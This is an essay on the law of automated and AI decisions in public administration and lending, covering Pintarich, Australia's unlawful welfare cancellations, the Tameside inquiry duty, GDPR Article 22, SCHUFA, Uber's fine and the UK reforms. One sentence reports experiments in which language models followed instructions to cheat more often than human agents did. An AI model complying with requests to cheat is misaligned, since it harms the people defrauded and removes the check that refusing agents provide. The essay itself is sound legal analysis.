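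A person who loses a benefit or pays a penalty is entitled to know why. This is a good reason to require an explanation but a weaker reason to require a human, since a language model can write explanations too. The explanation should give the actual grounds for the decision. If a scoring system rejects a claim and a second program then writes a plausible justification, the claimant will appeal against reasons that had nothing to do with the result. Humans can also misstate their grounds, since a judge influenced by something irrelevant is unlikely to mention it in her ruling. The duty to give reasons therefore supports requiring a human decision only where the human's stated reasons reflect the actual grounds more faithfully than the machine's. It does not support relying on an officer who signs a generated draft without reading it, because she has no reasons of her own to give.

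The chance to be heard is a stronger reason to require a human. A claimant may know something that isn't in the file, and a hearing is useful only if the listener can recognise that it matters and change the result. Machines can do some of this. In one of Nori and colleagues' simulated cases, MAI-DxO asked a hospital patient whether he had swallowed hand sanitiser, and he admitted it. An ordinary language model had ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong. But MAI-DxO's question was designed to get a particular kind of answer, whereas Taylor needed someone to doubt the background check itself. A human hearing an appeal could have done that, which again suggests that a human need not make the first decision.

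Another argument is that only someone who holds power on the public's behalf may jail or fine people, however accurate a machine might be. A legislature can answer that it confers this authority by statute, as the British Parliament did when it let computers decide benefits claims. A more practical version of the argument is that when a government needs thousands of officials to carry out a cruel policy, some may refuse. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, human agents refused instructions to cheat more often than language models did. This supports keeping humans where the state uses force, but less clearly where it pays pensions.

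Authority also depends partly on whether people accept it. The legal writer David Lat, in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, mentions research in which people viewed human judges as fairer than AI judges, a difference called the human-AI fairness gap. A 2018 survey by the consultancy Accenture, which Huq cites, found that most patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care, but this older evidence is less direct because virtual care can still involve a human doctor. The Regulatory Review suggests that the preference for humans may in time give way to demands for decisions by AI. Public opinion has some bearing on the law, since Shany (2023) lists broad political support among the ways in which advocates have justified new human rights. But a preference for humans is hard to interpret unless people know how accurate each option is, since someone who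 would rather have a human judge might change their mind on learning that the human errs twice as often.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that judgement should be *role-reversible*, meaning that in a democracy the people who make decisions should themselves be subject to the same kind of decision. A juror, unlike a machine, can think "there but for the grace of god" because she could one day be the defendant. They add, half in jest, that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) say that the argument holds even if machines become better in every utilitarian sense, because role-reversibility makes mercy possible and mercy cannot be automated.

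An obvious objection to role-reversibility is that many judges will never be in the position of the people they sentence. A well-paid judge could in theory be tried for stealing food, but she has little reason to fear it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, makes a deeper objection. He accepts that role-reversibility is necessary while the judges are human, but argues that it serves further ends, which a system of AI judges might achieve in other ways. For example, if its purpose is to stop judges from imposing burdens they would never bear, strict limits on sentences might work as well. That reply is less convincing for mercy, which means sparing someone a penalty that the rules allow. But a judge who shows mercy to some defendants may also withhold it from others for no good reason.

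### Sums, predictions and findings of fraud

How much these reasons matter depends on what is being decided. Suppose a trader imports goods worth 1,000,000 rupees, the duty is 10%, and the trader has paid 60,000 rupees of it. The trader owes another 40,000. Anyone can check this calculation, and it offers no opportunity for mercy, so having an official do it by hand only adds a risk of error. The trader must still be able to see the figures and object that the goods were worth less, but an official is needed only if the trader does object.

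Nobody can check a prediction the way they can check a sum, so a defendant can contest it only with facts the system lacks, such as a new job. The chance to be heard therefore matters more here. Even a perfectly calibrated prediction doesn't settle what to do. If a defendant has a 20% chance of missing her trial, somebody has to decide whether that is enough to jail her. A court could use the same predictions to reduce crime or to jail fewer people, as the two bail results show. Kleinberg and colleagues themselves insist on being clear about the link between predictions and decisions. A legislature could set the threshold for everyone in advance, which would satisfy the demand for human authority but leave no room for mercy in individual cases.

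The accuracy objection to requiring a human largely fails for questions of value, such as how severe a penalty should be, because there is no agreed answer to measure errors against. A machine might still be more consistent than a group of officials, which has some value for people whose outcome would otherwise depend on which official decides their case.

A finding that the trader committed fraud combines all these difficulties. It requires a judgement about what the trader knew and intended, and it condemns the trader as dishonest. It is also unclear what it would mean for a machine to judge fraud more accurately than an officer. A biopsy can confirm a diagnosis, but a tax authority's records mostly show which traders its officers judged to be fraudulent. A system trained on those records learns to predict the officers' decisions, including their mistakes, and a score of 95% would mean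 only that it agreed with them 95% of the time. The trader may say that a clerk misread a tariff code, and whether the officer should believe this may depend on how the trader answers her next question. The officer files tax returns herself, so she can imagine having to give such an explanation.

A tax authority could therefore let a computer assess the 40,000 rupees and involve an official only if the trader objects. An officer would still decide whether there was fraud, after hearing the trader's explanation and taking time to consider it. If a quota gave her only four minutes per case, the trader would be no better off for having a human decide, because she could not provide the hearing or the mercy that justified requiring one.

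## When a computer's output is a decision, and whose decision it is

A tax authority that wants a computer to assess the trader's 40,000 rupees may need a statute that allows it. In common-law countries, a power belongs to whoever the legislature gave it to. Long before computers, courts developed rules to stop office-holders from passing on their powers or exercising them mechanically.

### Older limits on handing over a power

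An official may not delegate a power without legal authority. If a computer appears to have made a decision, a court might therefore regard the power as unlawfully delegated, according to the Solicitors Journal's *AI and public law*.

Applied strictly, this rule would make government unworkable, because statutes give ministers far more powers than they could exercise in person. English judges addressed this in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). A wartime ministry had requisitioned a food company's factory, and the company complained that the minister had never considered the matter himself. Lord Greene answered that an official's decision is in law the minister's own, so officials can act in a minister's name without any delegation taking place. The minister must answer to Parliament for the decision, and for leaving important work to someone too junior.

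It is doubtful whether *Carltona* extends to software. A minister could answer to Parliament for a badly chosen program much as for a badly chosen official. But Greene assumed that some official had considered the case, and when a program decides, perhaps nobody has. Australian practice does not rely on the analogy. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the federal government's bills, tells departments in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under legislation.

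Officials also may not bind their discretion in advance, which lawyers call fettering. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970), a ministry that gave grants for industrial equipment refused them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords allowed the ministry to have such a rule, provided it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. A program with a £25 threshold can't consider new arguments, so somebody has to build in a way for unusual cases to reach a person. OPC notes that Australian Senate committees check bills for this danger.

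The third rule is that officials must make reasonable inquiries before they decide. This is the *Tameside* duty, after *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside*, reported in 1977. A newly elected council near Manchester had dropped its predecessor's plan to abolish grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to carry the plan out. The House of Lords held the order unlawful. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had put the right question to himself and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it.

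### Pintarich and the letter nobody read

None of these rules settles what counts as a decision, which was the issue in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late, and in November 2014 the tax office put his debt at A$1,156,787.72, including about $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. Ian Celantano, the officer handling the request, noted after a telephone call that Pintarich should pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with", and he asked for that in writing to show his bank.

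Celantano keyed some details into a template for bulk letters. The system generated a letter and sent it out over a Deputy Commissioner's name without Celantano reading it first. The letter stated that the tax office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Relying on the letter, the bank lent Pintarich money, and he paid on the due date. In May 2015, the office refused to waive most of the interest and asked for another $344,604.90. It later told him that it had issued the letter in error, and in 2016 it waived part of the interest. Pintarich argued in court that the office had already waived nearly all of the interest in the letter and could not decide the matter again.

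All three appeal judges thought that the letter, read naturally, settled the whole debt, but Pintarich lost two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive the interest required both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, so nobody had made the decision stated in the letter. He even believed, wrongly, that he had no authority to waive so much. The judges accepted that this might seem unfair, but thought such cases would probably be rare. They ordered Pintarich to pay the tax office's costs. They also refused to let him argue that the letter was a binding contract or a promise he had relied on, because he had not raised those arguments at the trial.

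Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would regard the result as a decision. Celantano had authority to waive the interest and had caused the letter to go out. Kerr considered him to be in the same position as an officer who dictates a letter, gets the wrong text back and signs it without checking. A court order, too, remains an order when the judge made a slip in it. Kerr doubted that such cases would stay rare as agencies automated more of their work, and he said the requirement of a human mental process might be becoming "an artefact of the past".

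The majority had reason to be cautious, because the statute allowed the Commissioner to waive interest only if satisfied of certain things, and Celantano had not been satisfied of any of them. But the majority's test lets an agency avoid being bound by a letter by proving that its own officer gave the matter no thought, and the agency holds most of the evidence about that. Kerr's approach would still have allowed some mistakes to be corrected. He pointed out that the tax office could have argued that the letter was an invalid decision, but had chosen not to.

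It is unclear how the majority's test applies to the tax officer who signs 360 penalties an hour. A court could find that she had made a decision, because she intends to issue each penalty, whereas Celantano never intended to waive the interest. If it found that she hadn't, the trader might escape the penalty, or might have no "decision" to appeal against. EU data protection law starts from the effect on the person, so even a credit score can be a decision.

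### Rules that name a decision-maker

Legislatures can avoid the question with an attribution rule. Australian statutes usually provide that a decision made by the operation of a computer system is "taken to be made by" a named office-holder, so courts don't have to look for a mental process. But the rule would have helped Pintarich only if somebody had authorised the letter program to decide about interest. Celantano was using it to write letters, and an attribution rule for automated decisions doesn't necessarily cover a drafting tool's errors.

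Australia, the United Kingdom and Germany all have laws on automated decisions, but only the Australian provision in the table attributes those decisions to an individual office-holder.

| Provision | What a computer may do | Whose act it is | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: Migration Act 1958, section 495A | Make decisions under specified parts of migration law | The minister's | The minister must have arranged for the program's use and must control it |
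| United Kingdom: Finance Act 2020, section 103 | Anything a tax officer can do under tax legislation | The tax authority's, with the same effect as an officer's | None stated for discretion |
| Germany: Fiscal Code, section 155(4) | Assess and correct taxes | The tax office's | An official must step in if there is reason to handle the case individually |
| Germany: Administrative Procedure Act, section 35a | Issue a complete administrative act | The authority's | Another legal provision must permit it, and the authority must have no discretion or margin of judgement |

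Section 35a in Germany bars the full automation of discretionary decisions, a distinction much like the one between calculating the trader's duty and finding him guilty of fraud. An official who has discretion may still use a computer's recommendation. Tax offices instead follow the Fiscal Code, which lets a taxpayer have an official look at a return by writing an explanation in a field provided for the purpose. This safeguard adds little work, because officials need not read the returns of people who have nothing unusual to explain. A legislature can also avoid a bar on automating discretion by abolishing the discretion, for instance by fixing a penalty at £100 for everyone. The fixed penalty is lawful and predictable, but no official can then spare a person who deserves leniency.

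Section 103 of the *Finance Act 2020* faced a harder test in the Court of Appeal in *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024). A taxpayer challenged late-filing penalties, including one of £574,422. He owed them only if an officer of HMRC, the British tax authority, had given him notice to file a return, and he asked HMRC to prove that an officer had. HMRC produced a microfiche and computer records showing that a notice had gone out, but no evidence of what any officer had done. The Upper Tribunal, which heard the first appeal, said that he would have won under the earlier law. But Parliament had passed section 103 in July 2020 and made it retrospective. The Court of Appeal held that HMRC no longer had to prove an officer's involvement, as long as the notice came from HMRC.

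The minister responsible, Jesse Norman, had told MPs that the changes "merely clarify legislation" (TheyWorkForYou, *HMRC*, 2020). On the Upper Tribunal's reasoning, Marano lost his case because of them. HMRC disputed that reasoning, and the Court of Appeal did not need to rule on it. A more general drawback is that a taxpayer can no longer defeat a notice by showing that HMRC cannot connect it with any officer, because section 103 attributes the act to the department, which has tens of thousands of staff.

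It is also uncertain how much automation section 103 covers. The Tax Journal's *Section 103* (2020) interpreted it as allowing HMRC to use artificial intelligence to carry out its functions. Lady Justice Asplin wrote in *Marano* that it "is not intended to authorise the use of artificial intelligence". But both sides agreed that HMRC had no computers that made decisions themselves, and she expressly left open whether the section would allow a process with no human involvement. HMRC would therefore take a risk by relying on section 103 to let an AI system decide who had been careless with a return.

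OPC goes further than section 103 by telling Australian drafters that a natural person, identified by position or title, must have ultimate responsibility for an automated decision. But where an agency has its own legal personality, OPC's list of suitable nominees includes "the entity itself", which is not a natural person.

### Does the named person answer for anything?

Australia's computer system for penalising unemployed people who miss appointments or other compulsory tasks has been badly run. By law, decisions its programs make count as those of the Secretary, the official who heads the employment department. Before April 2022, the Secretary had to cut or cancel a person's payments after persistent failures without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then replaced "must" with "may", so somebody had to consider whether a penalty was appropriate, for instance when a person missed a morning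 appointment but turned up later that day.

Nobody changed the software to reflect the law's new wording. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that when an official recorded that a job seeker had no reasonable excuse, the system still cancelled the payment immediately. 964 people lost their income support unlawfully this way before the Secretary paused the cancellations in July 2024. Another 45 automated cancellations followed under a different section. The department's lawyers had never meant the new wording to support automation and assumed that the policy staff understood the wording, while the policy staff assumed that the lawyers knew the process was automated.

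The attribution rule did some good here because it identified an office-holder, the Secretary, whom the Commonwealth Ombudsman could question and who had the power to stop the cancellations. The Secretary did stop them, though only after what the Ombudsman called a significant delay. But the Secretary could account only for how the department had run the system, and could not have explained why any one of the 964 people deserved to lose their payment, because nobody had considered it.

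Parliament had also told the Secretary to set rules protecting people who used the digital service, on matters such as natural justice and freedom from bias. More than three years later, the Secretary still hadn't done so. The Ombudsman could recommend that the Secretary comply but could not require it. An attribution rule therefore works best for decisions, such as the calculation of duty, that the program's rules and the figures entered fully explain. When the law calls for judgement, attributing the decision to a senior official does not mean that anyone has exercised judgement.

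On 20 October, Brookes (2026) reported in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that some of the most severe automated penalties would resume the following week. The department promised "necessary IT changes" and better guidance and training. Advocates for job seekers objected that the government had not shown how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions.

### Australia's unfinished framework

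Australia has no general law on how agencies may automate decisions. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* counted 46 pieces of primary legislation that authorise it, some with detailed safeguards and some with none. In July 2023, the royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, recommended a consistent legal framework. The government held a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025 and published the results in August 2025 in the department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform*. In July 2026 it assigned the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

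On 7 September 2026, ahead of the government's version, the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review, as The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports. The bill is still before parliament, and OPAX's page tracking its progress, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), lists no stage after the day it was introduced. Private members' bills rarely pass without government support.

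A narrower duty will take effect sooner, on 10 December 2026 (MinterEllison, *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision making*, 2026). From then, agencies and businesses covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies certain kinds of decisions they make with computer programs. This will tell people that a program is involved, but it gives them no right to have a person reconsider the result.

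### An official who does not know the error rate

No special rule is needed to attribute a decision to the official who signs it, but she must still comply with *Tameside*. Suppose she handles benefit claims, and an AI system flags some of them as fraudulent. The system classifies 95% of honest claims and 95% of fraudulent ones correctly. If 200 out of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, it flags 190 of those and 490 of the 9,800 honest claims, so about 72% of the flagged claims are honest. If the official knew only that the system was "95% accurate", she would probably trust a flag far too much, and without any information about its errors she couldn't tell how much weight to give it.

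That doesn't automatically make her decisions unlawful. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* explains that courts let public bodies choose how they inquire, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied that it had the necessary information. If she treats a flag as a reason to open the file and then decides from the claimant's bank statements, she has probably done enough. But if she refuses a claim because of the flag, she is using it as her main evidence without having asked how often it is wrong. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* makes a similar point about authorities that cannot explain the origin, relevance or quality of the data behind a decision.

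She does not have to measure the error rate herself. Her office could test the system and give every official the result, preferably as the share of flagged claims that turn out to be honest. A test next year would not usually invalidate this year's refusals, because the duty does not cover information that emerges after a decision unless the decision-maker should already have had it. That exception may well apply to an office that buys a fraud detector without testing it.

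The duty can also be stricter when more is at stake. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) discusses a 2025 case suggesting that the British home secretary must inquire more thoroughly before detaining migrants who show signs of severe mental illness. A supplier's secrecy does not always excuse a failure to inquire. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that a Welsh police force should have tried to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased, although the manufacturer would not disclose the training data. That ruling rested on a statutory equality duty, which is more demanding than *Tameside*, but an office that can't learn a system's error rate can at least avoid relying on that system to refuse claims.

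A claimant who wins on this ground usually gets a new decision rather than the benefit itself. The official may refuse the claim again, but only if she first finds out how reliable the flag is or checks the file without relying on it.

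## Bans on decisions made solely by machine

Under the *Tameside* duty, an official may rely on software as long as she inquires into it properly. France's law of January 1978 on computing, files and liberties was stricter. Article 2 barred judges from basing any decision that assessed a person's behaviour on an automated profile of that person. Public authorities and private companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for the decision. A judge therefore could not consider a computer's assessment of a defendant's character at all, but a bank could refuse a loan partly because of a computer's assessment of the borrower.

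European law adopted the milder version. Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive required member states to give people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated them, for instance their creditworthiness or performance at work. It made an exception for contract decisions that gave the person what she had asked for. A lender could approve loans by computer without special precautions, but if it refused them by computer, it needed safeguards such as letting the applicant put her point of view.

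In May 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive. The GDPR applies directly in every member state, and Article 22 contains the current rule.

### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 applies only if three conditions are all met, according to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's highest court that lawyers usually call *SCHUFA*, after the credit agency involved:

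1. There is a decision.
2. It is based solely on automated processing, which includes profiling.
3. It has legal effects for the person or affects her in a similarly significant way.

The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the court interpreted the word broadly. The regulation's preamble gives two examples of decisions the rule covers: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention.

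The CJEU held that Article 22, though worded as a right, is a "prohibition in principle" that applies even if nobody invokes it. A regulator can therefore act against a company even when the applicant never learns that a machine turned her down.

A solely automated decision is lawful in three situations:

- **Contract.** The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
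- **Law.** EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- **Consent.** The person has explicitly agreed.

The contract exception applies only if the automated decision is "necessary". The Article 29 Working Party, a body of national regulators that advised on EU data protection law until 2018, interpreted this word strictly in its guidelines on automated decisions. A method isn't necessary if an effective and less intrusive one exists. The regulators accepted that an employer might need software to draw up a shortlist if it had an exceptionally high number of applications for one job. A bank that already employs loan officers would find it harder to show that it needs software. The second exception covers Germany's computerised tax assessments, and the GDPR's preamble also mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion. Consent must be freely given, which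 is doubtful if a lender won't consider an application without it.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller (the organisation that determines why and how the data are used) must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Where a statute authorises the decision, Article 22 leaves the safeguards to that statute, but the CJEU held that they must include at least the same rights and sound statistical methods that keep the risk of errors low. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as data on health or political opinions, must meet stricter conditions. Because the exceptions are fairly wide, much of this ban works in practice as a right to human review after a machine has decided.

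### The word "solely"

A company can try to avoid Article 22 by adding a person to the process. If a program rejects a loan application and a clerk clicks "confirm" without considering the application, the company can say that the clerk made the decision, so the applicant has no right under Article 22 to have someone reconsider it.

The Working Party warned in its guidelines that companies could not escape the rule by fabricating human involvement. It said a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines do not bind courts, so courts had to decide how much a human had to do for a decision to fall outside the rule.

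In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. A lower court had accepted in 2021 that people made these decisions, since two members of a specialist team had to agree before Uber dismissed a driver. The appeal judges found that Uber had not shown that its staff's part was much more than symbolic, so they treated the dismissals as automated. In a parallel case they ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain how it used drivers' earnings profiles and fraud probability scores to allocate work. The Uber ruling puts pressure on companies to keep evidence of what their reviewers do. That seems fair, because a dismissed driver cannot find out how long the reviewers spent on his file.

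In a later and much more expensive case about deactivations, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. The case followed a 2020 complaint by a French human rights organisation on behalf of more than 170 drivers, as the French authority, CNIL, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority found that software had suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention". Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, and Uber will appeal. News reports such as Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, for Reuters, emphasised that Uber had not properly informed the drivers. *Meaningful Human Involvement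 Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) explains that the authority found breaches of both the ban itself and the duty to tell people about automated decisions. Uber says that people are now involved in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them. If so, any future dispute would be about how much those people do, as the Amsterdam case was.

The CJEU dealt with the loophole differently in *SCHUFA*. A lender refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions, because its customers decided whether to lend. A court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be the automated decision.

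The CJEU said that calculating a credit score could itself be a decision made solely by machine, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the Wiesbaden court, an insufficient score led a bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The calculation was fully automated, and it significantly affected the applicant because of how banks used the score. The CJEU therefore didn't have to examine what happened at the bank, since even a conscientious bank clerk would not have taken part in calculating the score.

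The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain an automated decision, and the applicant would have a right to an explanation only from the bank, which generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The ruling's reach depends largely on the facts of each case. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of the factual finding about how banks used it, so the same score could fall outside Article 22 if lenders gave it less weight. The ruling sets no percentage for "strongly" or "almost all". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the judgment as covering banks whose staff took part in decisions but followed the scores nearly every time. That is probably right for the agency's score, but the CJEU ruled only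 on the score, so it doesn't follow that every refusal by such a bank is itself solely automated.

The judgment also relies on the involvement of three parties: the applicant, the agency and the bank. If a bank calculated its own scores and passed them to its clerks, the applicant could still rely on the broad meaning of "decision", but not on the worry about a missing explanation, since the bank knows how its own model works. She might do better to argue, as the Uber drivers did, that the clerks' part was only symbolic.

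Hennis argues that the duty under Article 22 falls on whichever organisation decides about the person, regardless of who built the software, and that no contract can move it to a supplier. He is right that a bank can't meet that duty by buying a well-documented product. But after *SCHUFA*, a supplier that scores individual people may have made a decision of its own, in which case both companies have duties.

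The ruling did not make SCHUFA's business unlawful. As the law firm Michalsons notes, it left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided an exception. The judges there had already expressed serious doubts, partly because the German provision regulated how scores were used but not how they were calculated.

### What an explanation must contain

People can contest a decision much more effectively if they know the reasons for it. The GDPR's preamble mentions a right to an explanation, but Article 22 does not, and lawyers argued for years about whether the right existed. The CJEU largely settled the question in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found that she was not creditworthy enough. She asked the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, how it had reached that result.

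The court relied on Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form she can understand. A company cannot meet the duty by sending her a complex formula or by describing every step of the computation. The court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

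An agency could tell an applicant that she scored 480, that the lender required 500, and that she would have scored 530 without a missed phone bill from 2024. She could recognize that the bill belonged to the previous tenant of her flat without understanding the model. But such an explanation can be true and still omit something important, such as a postcode that also lowered her score by 40 points. The agency therefore has some influence over what she will contest, because it chooses which changes to report.

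Trade secrets don't automatically defeat the request. If the agency thinks the explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the interests in that case. But the judgment doesn't help someone if the decision about them falls outside Article 22, because this right to an explanation applies only to automated decisions. A company therefore has less to explain if it can show that a human took a real part in the decision.

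### The British rules

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. The EU rule leaves courts and regulators to decide when a decision is based solely on automated processing, whereas Article 22A defines it as one with no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling.

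| | EU: Article 22 | UK: Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary personal data | Forbidden unless the contract, law or consent exception applies | Generally allowed, with safeguards |
| Sensitive data | Forbidden unless an exception applies and there is also explicit consent or a substantial public interest | Forbidden without explicit consent, unless a contract or law requires or permits the decision and there is a substantial public interest |
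| Rights after the decision | Human intervention, a chance to comment, and a right to contest | The same |
| Telling the person | Required by separate articles | Listed among the safeguards |

For most decisions, the British change means that a company no longer needs a special reason to let a machine decide alone, though it still needs a lawful basis for using the data. That basis cannot be "recognised legitimate interests", a new one that covers matters such as preventing crime and responding to emergencies.

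The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had already explained what it expects of human reviewers in its guidance on AI and data protection, which it wrote for the old Article 22. Reviewers must check the system's recommendation and not apply it routinely. They need the authority and competence to go against it, and they should weigh it alongside all the available data and any other relevant factors. The regulator adds that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. Frequent agreement alone doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because a reviewer who properly assesses the output of a very accurate system should still agree with it most of the time.

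Article 22D lets the Secretary of State, with Parliament's approval, make regulations on whether human involvement in particular kinds of cases counts as meaningful. These could give employers and lenders a clear standard, such as a minimum amount of information that a reviewer must see. They could also make a brief check sufficient, which would take those decisions outside the safeguards.

The British approach gives companies less reason to hide that their decisions are automated, an advantage its critics may overlook. An EU company that admits its decisions are solely automated may have to stop making them, so it has a strong incentive to employ a clerk for appearance's sake. A British company that admits the same thing only has to inform people and offer them a review. But the machine's decision is final for people who don't ask for a review, either because they fail to notice the offer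 or because they assume the computer was right. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called Britain's law on AI "patchy and confused" and asked for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator.

### The proposed change to Article 22

The EU may also loosen its rule, though less than Britain has. The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law, on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The package would change Article 22.

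One change would reword the rule. People now have a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with three exceptions. The Commission's version would instead say that such decisions are allowed only in those three situations. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that this moves the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The two wordings logically permit the same decisions, but the change could still affect borderline disputes, because courts tend to interpret exceptions to a right narrowly and might be more generous with a list of permitted uses.

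The other change, which matters more for lenders and employers, would allow a decision to count as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. A bank with plenty of loan officers could then rely on the contract exception, which is difficult under the Working Party's strict interpretation. The Commission did keep a limit in the preamble, which says a company should use the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. But the company would not have to consider using a person instead. Applicants would keep their right to human intervention after the decision.

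The EU's data protection authorities said the changes needed clarification to be meaningful and legally sound, as SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* reports. National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, also resisted part of the plan. By March 2026 a draft compromise appeared to have dropped the change to the article's structure, a move that EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. An explanatory note of 17 April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirmed that the compromise would preserve the prohibition with limited exemptions, "as demanded by several delegations". The compromise still kept the looser test for contracts in the preamble. A later draft by the Council of the EU (2026) also restored the words "right not to be subject to a decision", and its preamble stated that a company is not prevented from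 automating a decision just because a human could make it. These drafts kept the ban in form but widened its most useful exception, the one for contracts.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks on a final text can start only when the European Parliament has settled its own position. That may take some time, since the privacy group noyb, in its *Ranking*, counted over 1,000 amendments in Parliament to the parts of the package on privacy. Until the institutions agree, the present Article 22 applies.

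### One loan refusal under both laws

Suppose the woman with the wrong phone bill on her record applies for a bank loan of €10,000 in Vienna or £10,000 in Leeds. A separate credit agency has given her a score of 480, and the bank's software recommends refusing anyone below 500. A clerk makes the final decision. In the past year, he has refused all 1,000 of his applicants who scored below 500.

In Vienna, the agency's score is almost certainly an automated decision under *SCHUFA*, so the agency needs an exception. It has no loan contract with her, but Article 22 refers to a contract with "a data controller", so it could argue that her proposed contract with the bank is enough. Otherwise it needs her explicit consent or a suitable national law. Whether the bank has also made a solely automated decision depends on what the clerk does. If he merely clicks "confirm", the bank has made one and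 needs an exception too. If he reads every file and has found no reason to disagree, the bank has a defence, though he would need to explain why he had never found one in 1,000 files. In either case she can ask the agency for an explanation and find out about the phone bill. Winning a complaint would not entitle her to the loan.

In Leeds, the bank doesn't need an exception to let its software refuse her, as long as the decision uses no sensitive data. It must tell her about the decision, let her comment on it and contest it, and provide a person who can intervene. If the bank offers her none of this because it claims the clerk was meaningfully involved, his record of 1,000 refusals would be good evidence against that claim, especially if he can't show how he assessed the files. She doesn't have that record, so she may need the regulator to obtain it. It is also less clear that she can demand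 an explanation from the agency, because British courts may take account of *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* but don't have to follow them. The CJEU decided both cases after the Brexit transition period ended.

Now suppose the clerk telephones applicants, looks at their bank statements and approves 300 of the 1,000. In Vienna, a low score now leads to refusal in 70% of cases rather than almost all. An applicant could still argue that the bank draws strongly on the score, but the argument is much weaker. If it fails, Article 22 applies to neither the score nor the refusal, and the applicant loses the rights to human intervention and an explanation that go with it. In Leeds, the safeguards for solely automated decisions do not apply either. Under both laws, applicants can still see their data and have mistakes corrected. The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit also requires member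 states, including Austria, to let borrowers obtain an explanation and a human review whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing, even if a person took part.

However, the clerk's overall record may not show how she handled a particular application. She may examine every application for more than 5,000 and approve half of them, but confirm the software's refusal of all the smaller ones without reading them. If the woman had asked for 3,000, nobody would have considered her case. The British definition refers to human involvement in taking "the decision", so the bank in Leeds could not rely on the care its clerk took over other people's applications. In Vienna, the agency might fall outside Article 22 because the bank often departs from its scores, but the bank's own refusal would still be solely automated.

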